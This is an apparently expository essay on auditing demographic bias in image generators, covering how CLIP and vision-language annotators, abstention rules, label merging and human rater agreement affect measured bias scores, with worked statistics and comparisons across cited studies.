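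There is a simple formula for this. Let s be the true score of a prompt, so that the larger gender has a share of (1 + s)/2. The chance that three independent images all show the same gender is (1 + 3s²)/4. The expected score is therefore

(1 + 3s²)/4 × 1 + (3 − 3s²)/4 × 1/3 = (1 + s²)/2

An evenly split prompt scores 0.5 on average instead of 0, while a prompt that produces only men still scores 1, so the inflation is largest for the least biased prompts. Dreamlike has more of these than the other two generators. Based on the human labels, nine of its 40 professions have a signed score between −0.3 and 0.3, compared with two for each of the others.

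The formula, applied to the human scores for all 100 prompts, gives scores of about 0.83 for Stable Diffusion XL, 0.81 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.76 for Dreamlike if each prompt has three random images and no labelling errors. CLIP-Prob's scores were 0.820, 0.794 and 0.801. The calculation is rough, because CLIP-Prob doesn't keep exactly three images of every prompt, but it suggests that small samples alone account for all of the inflation on the first two generators and about three-quarters of it on Dreamlike. The rest of Dreamlike's inflation could come from which images pass the filter.

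Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved a more general version of this result. They studied scores that summarise how much a model's performance varies between social groups, such as the average absolute distance from the mean. Random variation in each group's figure makes these scores too high on average, especially when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the score on random resamples of the data, doesn't solve the problem because it adds random variation of its own. The resulting interval can therefore miss the true value far more often than it should.

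Lum and colleagues calculated exactly how much one score, the variance between groups, is inflated. The inflation equals the average sampling variance of the groups' figures, so an auditor can estimate and subtract it. An auditor who wants to keep the absolute score can instead generate images until each prompt has enough usable ones. A strict filter then requires more images but inflates the score less, though it can still select an unrepresentative set.

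### The repaired detector

CLIP was good at telling men from women but couldn't filter out unsuitable images, which FairFace did well, so Lyu and colleagues combined the two in CLIP-Enhance. It first discards images in which FairFace's face detector finds no clear face. A second detector, YOLOv8, then draws a box around each person. If the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest, CLIP-Enhance discards the image, because a viewer might not know which person is the subject. Otherwise it crops the image to one person and uses CLIP to classify that person's gender.

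CLIP-Enhance scored the three generators at 0.756, 0.721 and 0.628, between 0.47% and 1.23% away from the human scores. Its average error on single prompts was 0.048 to 0.073, about half of plain CLIP's. Both use the same gender classifier, so most of plain CLIP's error must have come from the images it was given, not from an inability to tell men from women.

Lyu and colleagues designed the detector after studying what went wrong on these 6,000 images and then tested it on the same images, so the good results may not hold for other prompts. Prompts that ask for a group, for example, might cause problems that the team had no reason to prepare for.

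### Choosing a label

The wording of the options can matter more than the choice of generator. *EquiSteer* (2026), which presents a method for making a generator's output more balanced, measured how many of the generated people wore glasses. It first had CLIP choose between "A photo of a person" and "A photo of a person wearing eyeglasses". The first description also fits a person with glasses, and CLIP tended to choose it. The paper then used BLIP, an older VLM, with a direct question about whether anyone in the image was wearing glasses. In Stable Diffusion XL's images of doctors, CLIP detected glasses in 9.8% and BLIP in 88.1%.

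The choice of annotator even changed whether the method appeared to work. The target was for glasses to appear in 50% of the images. On the generator SANA-1.5, the average distance from this target fell by 6.8 percentage points according to CLIP's labels but rose by 8.6 points according to BLIP's. The researchers consider BLIP more reliable here, so the increase is probably the correct result.

CLIP's errors can also make a method look less effective than it is. For body type (slim, average or heavy), CLIP's labels showed the method reducing Stable Diffusion XL's parity gap by 31%. Labels from GPT-4o, which agreed well with human raters, showed a 62% reduction for the same images.

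An annotator can also answer in free text, which avoids forcing an image into a category that doesn't fit but makes the answers harder to compare or count. *FairJudge* (Al Sahili, Fetanat and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4.1 label people's race and age with and without a fixed list. With the list, its measured accuracy was 82% for race and 93% for age. In free text, it was 11.2% and 0.9%. GPT-4.1 could still judge age, but the scoring program marks an answer such as "in her forties" wrong, even if it is correct, because it doesn't match the list entry "middle-aged".

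### Allowing the annotator to abstain

An "unknown" option lets an annotator abstain instead of guessing, but it can distort a bias score even when every label is correct. Suppose a generator draws 50 men and 50 women, and the annotator abstains on 10% of the men and 40% of the women, perhaps because more of the women appear in profile. It labels 45 men and 30 women, all correctly. The measured share of men is 60%, which is 10 points above parity even though the generator is balanced. An auditor with human labels for a sample should therefore compare both abstention rates and accuracy between groups.

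The evidence that abstention improves accuracy is weaker than it looks. Al Sahili and colleagues removed the "unspecified" option and found that LLaMA-4's accuracy fell from 99% to 45% on gender and from 69% to 35% on race. But they count an abstention on gender or race as an error, so replacing abstentions with guesses can't lower the score. Something else must have lowered it, perhaps a change in the format of the answers. Their test of Google's Gemini is just as hard to interpret because it compares two versions of the model.

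How a study scores abstentions can also affect its reported accuracy. For religion and culture, Al Sahili and colleagues exclude abstentions when calculating accuracy. For disability, they count an abstention as "no disability". In their own set of 469 images, 87.2% have no disability label, so an annotator that always abstained would be 87.2% accurate. GPT-4.1 is modestly better than that, at 93.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is worse, at 79.5%.

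If its annotator answers "unknown", *BiasIG* instead clears the conversation and asks again, discarding the image only if the failures persist. This keeps images that the annotator failed to label because of a passing error. It also gives the annotator several chances to guess at ambiguous images, and a guess on the second attempt counts as much as a confident first answer.

Automated annotators don't always choose "unclear" when people would, even if they have the option. Girrbach and colleagues compared their gender classifier with two human annotators on 648 images and found no case in which it confused men with women. The disagreements arose where people had chosen "unclear" or "mixed" and the classifier chose a gender, sometimes based on clothing when the person was mostly hidden. If an annotator counts a hidden figure in overalls as a man, the audit's result reflects the annotator's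 stereotype as well as the generator's.

### Merging synonyms and counting

Free-text labels must be grouped into concepts before anyone can count them. The *ContextBias* audit by Kolli and colleagues records the objects, garments and activities in each image as free text. It converts each term into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups terms with similar numbers, so that "lab coat" and "white medical coat" end up together. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, reduces each group to a single concept.

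Mistakes at this stage change the measured bias. The audit's main measure, Bias Intensity, is 0 when all labels are equally common and 1 when a single label covers every image:

Bias Intensity = 1 − H / log(number of labels)

H is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the labels. Suppose the annotator describes five of ten pictures of doctors as showing a lab coat, three as showing a white medical coat and two as showing scrubs. With three separate labels, Bias Intensity is 0.06. Merging the two coat labels raises it to 0.28. Merging too much causes the opposite error, for example if a chef's jacket and a surgeon's gown get the same label.

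An auditor also has to decide whether to count people, images or both. A picture of one man and three women can count as four people, 25% of them men, or as one mixed image. Girrbach and colleagues label both each person and the whole image.

Whether an auditor pools labels across occupations or scores each occupation separately can reverse a finding. Kolli and colleagues asked whether generators rely less on stereotypes when a prompt puts a worker in an unrelated place, such as a doctor in a supermarket. When they pooled the labels of all 92 occupations, average Bias Intensity rose from 0.452 without any context to 0.499 in unrelated places. When they calculated it for each occupation and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. Both results are correct, because the unrelated settings made the occupations look more like one another but did not, on average, make the images within each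 occupation more uniform.

Small samples could also have distorted this comparison, since they tend to make entropy estimates too low, which makes Bias Intensity too high. Kolli and colleagues therefore used the same number of images in each condition when they calculated averages by occupation.

### Checking a pipeline with 30 attributes

*ContextBias*, from August 2026, gives an example of a recent VLM pipeline. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fills in a form for each image, covering 30 attributes of the scene, the camera angle, the objects and the people. For most attributes, it picks from a fixed list that includes "unknown". It is instructed to record only what is visible and not to infer anyone's identity or intentions. The analysis excludes the "unknown" answers.

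Kolli and colleagues checked the pipeline in two ways. In the first, they wrote 220 prompts that state an attribute, such as "a photo of a male bartender", and generated ten images from each on four generators. The pipeline found the stated attribute in 90.2% of the images. It was correct on gender at least 99.3% of the time on every generator, but on framing (how tightly the picture is cropped) it was correct between 58% and 68% of the time.

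This task is easier than the audit itself because a generator prompted to draw a man usually draws an obvious one, whereas audit prompts leave the attribute unspecified. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but the task is also easier for two other reasons.

The test attributes came from the labels the pipeline had found most often for each occupation, so the prompts include "a female flight attendant" and "a surgeon wearing gloves". A VLM that made little use of the image and guessed from the occupation would get many of these right. An audit also has to detect male flight attendants, and a test of typical cases doesn't show whether the annotator can do that.

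The check also catches only missed attributes, not attributes reported where they are absent, because every image should contain its stated attribute. Accuracy therefore equals recall for every generator. An annotator that labeled everyone as wearing gloves would get a perfect score on the surgeons, and an audit based on its labels would find gloves in every profession.

The check is too strict in one respect, because it counts an error against the annotator when the generator doesn't follow the prompt. The same annotator's accuracy on skin tone was 100% for images from Qwen-Image but only 50% for those from FLUX.1. Some of that gap may be due to FLUX.1 not following the prompts. Al Sahili and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own image set, where the labels also come from the prompts.

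The second check is closer to the audit. Three student annotators looked at 120 sets of ten images, drawn from the ordinary prompts. For each set they answered 23 questions, choosing the most common label and using a slider to show how many of the ten images it fitted. Pairs of annotators agreed on 91.4% of their answers, while the pipeline agreed with the human consensus on 82.6%. The pipeline therefore disagreed with the consensus about twice as often as the annotators disagreed with one another.

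That is a respectable result, but it applies to sets of images. If the pipeline mislabels two of ten pictures, it can still choose the right label for the set. The figure also combines questions of very different difficulty. The pipeline's kappa of 0.822 is barely lower than its raw agreement, which implies an expected chance agreement of only about 2%. For a question with two likely answers, such as gender, chance agreement would be at least 50%. An auditor therefore can't use the reported kappa to judge how well the pipeline labels gender.

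Kolli and colleagues conclude that annotator errors are unlikely to explain their findings. This is convincing for the strongest patterns. Every generator showed dancers as women in 98% to 100% of images, and GPT-5-mini is very unlikely to have mistaken large numbers of men for women. A difference of a few percentage points on an attribute such as skin tone would need its own check against human labels.

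### Choosing and training an annotator

*BiasIG* compared five existing models before choosing one as its automated annotator. The comparison used 1,000 generated images spread across all the groups in the audit. Ten trained annotators from varied ethnic backgrounds labelled the main person in each image, and the paper measured how often each model gave the same labels.

| Annotator | Sex | Race | Age |
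|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 32.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100% | 78.9% | 61.5% |
| InternVL | 100% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
| InternVL after fine-tuning | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

InternVL had the best average accuracy and became the annotator, although it was worse on race than three of the other four models. An auditor interested only in race would have picked MiniCPM-V-2, which was the worst of the five on age. A single accuracy figure for "demographics" is therefore a poor basis for choosing an annotator.

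The researchers then fine-tuned InternVL, training it further for this task on 195,028 face photographs labeled for gender, race and age. The photographs came from the dataset used to train FairFace. Accuracy rose by 24 points on race and 13 on age. These large gains suggest that much of the original error came from where InternVL set the boundaries between categories. The boundary between "young" and "middle-aged", for example, is partly a convention that an annotator can learn from examples.

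The test can't support *BiasIG*'s description of the result as better than human consensus in ambiguous cases, because any disagreement with the human labels counts as an annotator error. The 1,000 test images also had roughly balanced groups, while the people shown in a real audit's images can be overwhelmingly young and white. Accuracy on a balanced set gives every group a fair weight, but it doesn't predict the share of wrong labels in an unbalanced set.

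Girrbach and colleagues trained their gender classifier without human labels. Three vision-language models labelled three million bounding boxes, and the researchers selected 100,000, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models. The classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out images selected in the same way. On two datasets with human labels, it was 95% and 90% accurate, though errors in the human labels may partly explain the 90% figure. These two results are a better guide to how it would perform in an audit, because images on which three models agree are easier than average, and if all three make the same mistake, the classifier learns it as the correct answer.

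## How well human raters agree with one another

A model's agreement figure means little without a human baseline, which is how well human raters agree with one another on the same task. The VLM pipeline of Kolli and colleagues agreed with the human consensus on 82.6% of the questions in its check, which looked weak because pairs of people agreed on 91.4%. If those pairs had agreed on only 70%, the same 82.6% could have been an excellent result.

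How well human raters agree depends heavily on what they have to judge. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), four annotators independently labelled the gender and race of people in images from DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three people rated each of 1,200 generated images on skin tone, age and apparent wealth. The table also includes agreement between the two annotators in the audit by Lyu and colleagues. All the figures are corrected for chance, and Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

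| What people judged | Agreement | Measure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | Cohen's kappa | Lyu and colleagues |
| Gender | 0.82 | Fleiss' kappa | *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* |
| Race | 0.74 | Fleiss' kappa | *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* |
| Skin tone, six types | 0.77 | Krippendorff's alpha | Dinkar and colleagues |
| Age range | 0.67 | Krippendorff's alpha | Dinkar and colleagues |
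| Socio-economic status | 0.23 | Krippendorff's alpha | Dinkar and colleagues |

The studies used different images and raters, so small differences in agreement between them mean little. But agreement was lower for socio-economic status than for skin tone even with the same raters and images. All 60 of those raters were women aged 20 to 35 living in the UK, and a more varied group might have agreed less.

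### How unreliable raters lower a correlation

A rater's label is partly what other raters would also see and partly individual error, such as a slip or an unusual idea of where middle age begins. A model can predict the shared part but not the individual errors, so even a perfect model can't correlate perfectly with one person's labels. Statisticians call this effect attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the raters × reliability of the model)

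Reliability is the fraction of the variance in labels that comes from the judgment raters share. If raters' errors are independent, the correlation between two raters' labels estimates reliability. The true correlation is the correlation that the automated annotator's labels would have with the human labels if neither contained random errors.

If two raters correlate at 0.6, a model that captured their shared view perfectly would correlate with either of them at √0.6, or 0.77. If we treat alpha as the reliability, the highest correlation a model could reach with one of Dinkar and colleagues' raters is about 0.87 for skin tone and 0.48 for socio-economic status. A correlation of 0.45 would therefore be poor for skin tone but close to the maximum for socio-economic status.

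The formula applies to Pearson's r and only roughly to Spearman's rho. It also assumes that the model and the raters make unrelated errors. If both base their skin tone ratings on a person's apparent race, their shared errors raise the correlation, and the formula treats the increase as agreement on the true skin tone.

### One rater against the rest

Averaging several raters removes much of their individual error, so both models and people nearly always correlate better with the average of ten people than with one of them. Studies often compare a model's correlation with the average of ten raters to the correlation between two single raters, which unfairly favors the model. A fair comparison measures the model and a person each against the average of other people.

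The expected figure for a person follows from the pairwise correlation. Say ten raters' scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.6. One rater's covariance with the average of the other nine is then also 0.6. The sum of nine raters' scores has a variance of 9, from their own variances, plus 72 × 0.6 = 43.2, from the covariances between them. Dividing 52.2 by 9² gives 0.644 as the variance of the average. The correlation is therefore

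0.6 / √0.644 = 0.75

For any number of raters k and pairwise correlation r, the general form is

one rater with the average of k others = r / √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

To match a typical rater, a model would need a correlation of 0.75 with the panel's average. A model that scored 0.70 would fall short of this, even though its score is above the human baseline of 0.6. The table shows how the 0.75 figure changes with panel size, along with the highest correlation a perfect model could reach.

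| Raters in the average | A further rater would score | A perfect model would score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

A model that scores between the two figures is better than one rater and may be as good as several. With ten raters in the reference, the average of four new raters would score about 0.90, so a model that also scored 0.90 could replace a panel of four, judging by correlation alone.

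*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a language model with human raters at judging which of two written arguments was better. The model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of people agreed only 56.0% of the time. But a typical rater matched the majority about 65.2% of the time, which reduces the model's lead from 16 points to about 7. The 65.2% figure slightly favours people because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, and the paper also includes a comparison that leaves one person out.

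The choice of measure can also change which models seem adequate. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 language models as judges of text. Of these, 36 had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those 36 also had a kappa with human raters similar to the kappa between human raters, which averaged 0.801.

### Disputed items can flatter a model

A model can agree with people overall about as well as they agree with one another and still make errors that people would not. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority answer and the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model gave a different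 answer 11% of the time.

Alpha between the model and the human majority on those items was 0.83, compared with 1.00 among the people. That gap overstates the model's disadvantage, because Elangovan and colleagues chose these items for their perfect human agreement, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them. But the 11% still matters because people found these items clear.

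Items on which human raters disagree hide an automated annotator's errors. If two people disagree on a question with two possible answers, a coin toss always agrees with one of them, so it seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. In a bias audit, this would mean checking the automated annotator first on images where all raters saw a woman or all saw a man.

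They also point out that people's errors tend to be random, while a model's are more systematic. Repeated runs of Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with one another at an alpha of about 0.96, so averaging them would remove little of the model's error, whereas averaging different people's ratings removes much more of theirs.

### A skin-tone benchmark with 60 volunteers

A recent benchmark found that small VLMs rated skin tone better than the average person did. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) wanted to audit whether image generators give people lighter skin when the prompt says they come from a high-income family. To choose an annotator, they tested three VLMs and 60 people on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the scale to represent a wider range of skin tones than the six-type Fitzpatrick scale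 used in dermatology.

The test used MST-E, a set of 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied poses and lighting. Each VLM received a photograph next to a picture of the scale and returned a number, and it processed the whole set three times. The volunteers found the survey through QR codes at the Technical University of Munich. About 210 people started it and 60 finished, each labelling 108 photographs.

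| Annotator | Mean error, in points | Exact matches | Right third of the scale | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35.2% | 81.1% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.98 | 26.8% | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19.0% | 71.5% | 0.57 |
| Best person | 1.20 | 37.0% | 72.2% | 0.60 |
| Average person | 1.46 | 25.6% | 59.0% | 0.34 |
| Worst person | 1.60 | 19.4% | 51.9% | 0.20 |

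Maurya and colleagues calculated kappa after merging the ten tones into light (1–3), fair (4–6) and dark (7–10), so a kappa of 0.71 doesn't show whether GPT-5 mini can distinguish a 4 from a 6. The best human rater had slightly more exact matches than GPT-5 mini, although they conclude that the model beat that rater on every metric they report. That rater judged only 108 photographs, so the difference in exact matches could easily be chance. GPT-4o mini gave no usable answer to about a quarter of its queries, and its scores exclude those queries.

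The comparison is fair in one important respect, because it measured people and models against the same outside standard. It also shows convincingly that GPT-5 mini was closer to that standard than a typical untrained volunteer was. But a human audit would normally train its raters and combine their labels, whereas the "average person" here is an average of individual scores, not a consensus.

Trained people did much better on the same set, MST-E, which Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) published in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, partly to help train annotators. They collected 25 labels per image from trained crowd workers, and the median was on average 0.78 points from the reference label in both good and poor lighting. Panels of five professional photographers came within 0.78 points in India and 0.84 in the United States. These distances are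 not strictly comparable with GPT-5 mini's 0.93, because the photographers labelled only selected images and the two papers calculated their averages differently, but they give no reason to think that GPT-5 mini would beat a trained panel.

### What the reference labels record

MST-E has 1,515 images but only 19 expert labels, one for each person. One of the researchers labelled the images first. Monk then chose the photograph that best represented each person's skin tone and approved its label. All other images of that person, including those in poor light, have the same label.

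The benchmark therefore measures how well an annotator corrects for lighting to recover a tone that the scale's creator approved. This makes sense for a photograph of a real person, but a generated person has no skin tone apart from the one in the picture. If most viewers see a dimly lit generated face as a 7, then 7 is arguably the right label for a bias audit, even if the face would look like a 5 in better light. The benchmark would count that 7 as a two-point error.

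Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that generated faces may differ from photographs in texture and lighting, and that the annotators should be tested directly on generated images. In their audit, GPT-5 mini labelled 2,515 generated portraits covering 210 occupations. Low-income prompts produced darker skin with all three generators, by 0.79 points for Grok 2, 1.54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 1.61 for GPT-5 Image mini.

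These differences are probably real, although they are not much larger than the annotator's mean error. Random errors largely cancel over hundreds of portraits, and a constant error affects high-income and low-income portraits equally. The errors would create a false difference only if GPT-5 mini rated the same skin as darker when, for example, the person wore shabby clothes. That is possible, and comparing its ratings with human labels on a sample of the portraits would test it.

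The share of light-skinned people is less certain. Maurya and colleagues count tones 1 to 5 as light, which makes 59.7% of GPT-5 Image mini's low-income portraits light. The average tone of these portraits was 5.13, so many were close to the cut-off. An annotator that rated every face one point darker would report a much lower share, but the difference between income groups would barely change.

### Region, background and instructions

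Two studies from 2023 show how much skin-tone labels depend on who the raters are and how the researcher sets up the task. Schumann and colleagues hired crowd workers in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. Raters within each region agreed closely. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in labels that comes from real differences between the people pictured, ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. But labels differed systematically between regions.

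The photographers' labels gave an early hint that region matters. For one person whose reference label was 6, photographers in India mostly chose 3 to 5 and those in the United States 5 to 7. This is weak evidence by itself, because Schumann and colleagues ran 36 such comparisons and found three significant differences, when chance alone would produce about two. The much larger crowd study confirmed that region matters, but the median over all regions was still within one point of the reference label for 18 of the 19 people.

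The high intraclass correlations may be lower in an audit, because the people in MST-E cover the whole scale. Their reference labels have a variance of about 8, so a correlation of 0.90 implies an error variance of about 0.9. With the same error variance, images whose true tones had a variance of only 1 would give a correlation of about 0.53. Generated images can be this uniform. In the audit by Maurya and colleagues, the labels for high-income portraits had variances between 0.66 and 1.17, depending on the generator.

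A rater's profession can also affect their ratings. In a pilot study, dermatologists tended to estimate the skin tone under a person's clothes, as they might with a patient. Photographers judged the skin tone shown in the picture, which was what Schumann and colleagues wanted.

In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked 165 raters in the United States to mark the lightest and darkest skin tone that could fit each image, so a wider range meant the rater was less sure. Raters generally gave narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light instead of light to dark. They agreed with one another more on portraits than on medical images of skin without a full face. A face gives useful context, but it also lets raters infer a person's race and adjust the skin tone to fit, so the extra agreement may partly come from shared assumptions about race.

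The raters' own skin tone had no significant effect in this study. But 78% of them were white and few had dark skin, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Barrett and colleagues also reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that used skin-tone labels. Only nine described the labelling process, analysed how uncertain the labels were and reported the mix of skin tones, so readers can't work out a human baseline from most of the others.

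Schumann and colleagues recommend ten raters per image, two from each of five regions, or five if the images are clear enough. The usual number at the time was three. If an audit concerns users in one region, they suggest considering raters from that region. This advice is expensive to follow. Their crowd labels cost about $780,000, though that also covered thousands of ordinary web photographs.

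### Disagreement as noise and as information

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise try to remove it by writing clearer instructions, averaging ratings from more people, or dropping raters who disagree too often. Dai and colleagues, for example, excluded one rater whose average correlation with the others was about 0.3, below their preset limit of 0.40. This is reasonable if the rater was careless, but a careful rater who notices something the others miss can have an equally low correlation. Asking raters to label some images twice would help tell the two apart, because careless raters change their answers more often than careful ones.

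Other researchers treat disagreement as information about which people notice which problems. *SoS* (2026) deliberately chose three annotators from different cultural backgrounds to label generated images, and accepted a moderate Fleiss' kappa of 0.55. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people from several countries judged how image generators portray their own cultures. Only the youngest South Korean participant found several images demeaning, partly because of how they showed "double eyelids", a feature tied to beauty standards in South Korea. A majority vote would have removed this objection.

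In the largest of these studies, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters to judge how harmful 1,000 generated images and their prompts were. The raters came from 30 groups defined by combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and each image got at least 20 to 30 ratings. Overall reliability was only 0.24, but the researchers had chosen images on which earlier raters disagreed, so agreement would probably be better on a typical set of images.

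The differences between groups were real but modest. The probability that a black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The age difference is statistically significant but too small to matter. Most groups agreed among themselves only slightly more than with outsiders, with black raters under 44 the clearest exceptions. Demographic background therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

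Small average differences can change the verdict on individual images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters from one ethnic group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, the Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the comparison panels passed as safe. Trained policy raters and automated safety classifiers also missed many bias cases that the diverse raters saw as harmful. The raters in *Just a strange pic* (2025) often found bias in images whose prompts gave little sign of it, so checking the prompts alone would not have replaced them either.

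What an automated annotator should aim for depends on whether disagreement among raters is treated as noise or as information. If it is noise, the annotator should match the consensus of many raters, and a model that does this better than a single person can reasonably replace that person. If it is information, the model should reproduce the spread of answers, which it can fail to do even when it closely matches the majority. Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure for this second case, based on the distance between the distributions of human and model labels.

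Using the majority label instead of averaging viewers' responses can change even a simple gender count. Suppose a generator draws 20 androgynous people, and for each one 60% of viewers see a man and 40% see a woman. A large panel's majority vote labels all 20 as men, which is 50 percentage points from an even split. Averaging the responses gives 60% men, which is only 10 points from an even split. An automated annotator that copied the majority perfectly would therefore make the generator look far more one-sided than it does to the people who view its images. When nearly all viewers agree on each image, the two methods give almost the same result, so an auditor can also use the human baseline to judge how much the choice of method matters.

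An auditor could try to keep the spread of answers by prompting a model to respond as different kinds of people. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma model. Without demographic instructions, its scores had an average Kendall's tau of 0.02 with the human ratings. When the prompt told it to answer as a particular kind of person, for example an Asian woman of a certain generation, tau rose to 0.23. They describe this as low, but the raters' own reliability was 0.24. Although the two measures aren't directly comparable, the model may have been about as close to a given rater as another person would have been. But the improvement was similar for every group, so it doesn't show that the model had learned how the groups' views differ.

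## Where people and models disagree

A human baseline shows how much disagreement to expect from an automated annotator, but not which images they will disagree about or why. The auditor needs to know why because different causes need different remedies. A model that guesses the gender of people with hidden faces may need an "unknown" option, while gaps in the human labels require better reference labels and no change to the model.

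### Twelve raters, two models and 300 images

Dai and colleagues compared human and VLM ratings on 100 randomly drawn cases from IMPLICIT-Bench, their benchmark of stereotypes in generated images. Each case has a stereotype and three images of the same scene: one from a neutral prompt, one from a prompt that names the stereotypical attribute and one from a prompt that names its opposite. Twelve human raters first judged whether the stereotype exists in society, then scored the three images for stereotyping on the benchmark's 0–5 scale. They saw the images in random order and didn't know which prompt had produced which image. Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 scored the same 300 images on the same scale.

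The raters recognised the stereotype in 75.9% of their answers and were unsure in another 16.8%. On average they gave 3.78 to the stereotype images, 3.17 to the neutral ones and 1.60 to the opposites. Qwen3-VL's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the raters' average, and Gemma-4's had 0.78. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.65, so we'd expect one rater to correlate at about 0.785 with the average of the others. By this measure, either VLM agreed with the raters about as closely as one more person would have.

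That result depends on the choice of VLM. InternVL3 reached only 0.46 on the same images. Unlike InternVL3, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 had also helped select the benchmark's prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

The overall correlations also combine two very different results:

| Type of stereotype | Cases | Two raters | One rater with the rest (expected) | Qwen3-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
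| Race, gender, profession, age | 76 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All others | 24 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| All cases | 100 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Both VLMs did slightly better than a typical rater on race, gender, profession and age, but much worse on the other types, such as religion, disability and socio-economic status. Noisy human ratings can't explain much of the drop, because the raters agreed with one another almost as well on these other types as on the first four. The drop remains statistically significant when the test treats each case, rather than each image, as one observation.

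The grouping may exaggerate the contrast a little. A second set of racial stereotypes, from another dataset, is among the "others" because its results depended on the VLM. Both VLMs correlated with people at only 0.62 on that set, compared with 0.83 and 0.88 on the main set.

The figures for individual bias types are mostly too uncertain to use. Gemma-4's perfect correlation on sexual orientation is based on three images, and Qwen3-VL's correlation of 0.02 on nationality is based on six. The raters were unpaid student volunteers from the researchers' own group in Melbourne, while the stereotypes mostly come from the United States. A more varied panel might have agreed less with each other and with the models.

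Even with a correlation near 0.8, a model can make serious errors on single cases. Qwen3-VL reversed the human order of the stereotype image and its opposite in 12 of the 100 cases, and Gemma-4 did so in 16. Some of these may be near ties, but two images that Dai and colleagues describe clearly are not.

### Objects as evidence about a person

The prompt "A woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall" was meant to contradict a gender stereotype, and the image does show a woman. Both VLMs gave the image 4, while the twelve human raters gave it an average of 0.42. The human scores add up to 5, so at least seven raters gave it 0.

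Dai and colleagues think both models treated the trophies as a strongly masculine cue and scored the image as stereotypical despite the woman in it. The instructions may have contributed to this, because the VLMs were instructed to consider objects and settings as well as people. Asking only about the person would probably have produced fewer such errors. Comparing the two VLMs would not have exposed the problem, because they gave the same score.

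Context doesn't always affect a model in this way. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) measured a gender signal inside VLMs and found almost none for an empty construction site. Adding a man or a woman moved the signal towards that person's gender, so a visible person can outweigh a stereotypical setting. The title describes the harder case, in which the image leaves the person's gender unclear.

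### Social meaning that a model misses

The opposite error occurred on a neutral prompt, "A person driving a golf cart to help someone on a resort path". The raters gave the resulting image an average of 4.25 for racial stereotyping, and Qwen3-VL gave it 0. Dai and colleagues attribute the human scores to the pairing of a resort with service staff, which they consider a strong racial cue.

The details of a scene like that are easy to see, but the stereotype lies in who is serving whom, and to object to it, a viewer has to know what that arrangement has meant. The human raters had read the stereotype before scoring the image, which may have made them look for it, but Qwen3-VL's instructions also named the stereotype.

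*Whose Values Are Generated?*, from November 2026, gives a better idea of how often models miss social meaning. It covers six opposed pairs of cultural values, such as equal or unequal standing between a teacher and students, so each image has twelve values to check. Three VLMs proposed visual evidence for each value, and three VLMs decided by majority vote whether the evidence was present and relevant. Three people then reviewed the proposals for each of 60 images, without knowing which model had made them or how the vote had gone.

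Across 720 decisions, people found support for a value in 286 and the VLMs in 202, and both found it in 187. They disagreed on 114 decisions, and in 99 of these, people found support and the VLMs did not.

When people accepted evidence that the VLMs had not, a model had usually already described the relevant detail and the majority of models had rejected it. People accepted 170 of the 248 proposals that the VLMs had voted down, and added only 17 pieces of evidence that no model had proposed. The reviewers may have been too willing to accept suggestions, although they turned down most of the proposals in a second set, which the VLMs had made from the prompt without seeing the image.

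The VLMs had particular trouble with uncertainty avoidance, the preference for rules and predictability over ambiguity. In a separate test, the researchers had two generators each draw a teacher with a ruler who was filling every slot of a rigid timetable. The VLMs, by vote, found a preference for certainty in only one of the two pictures.

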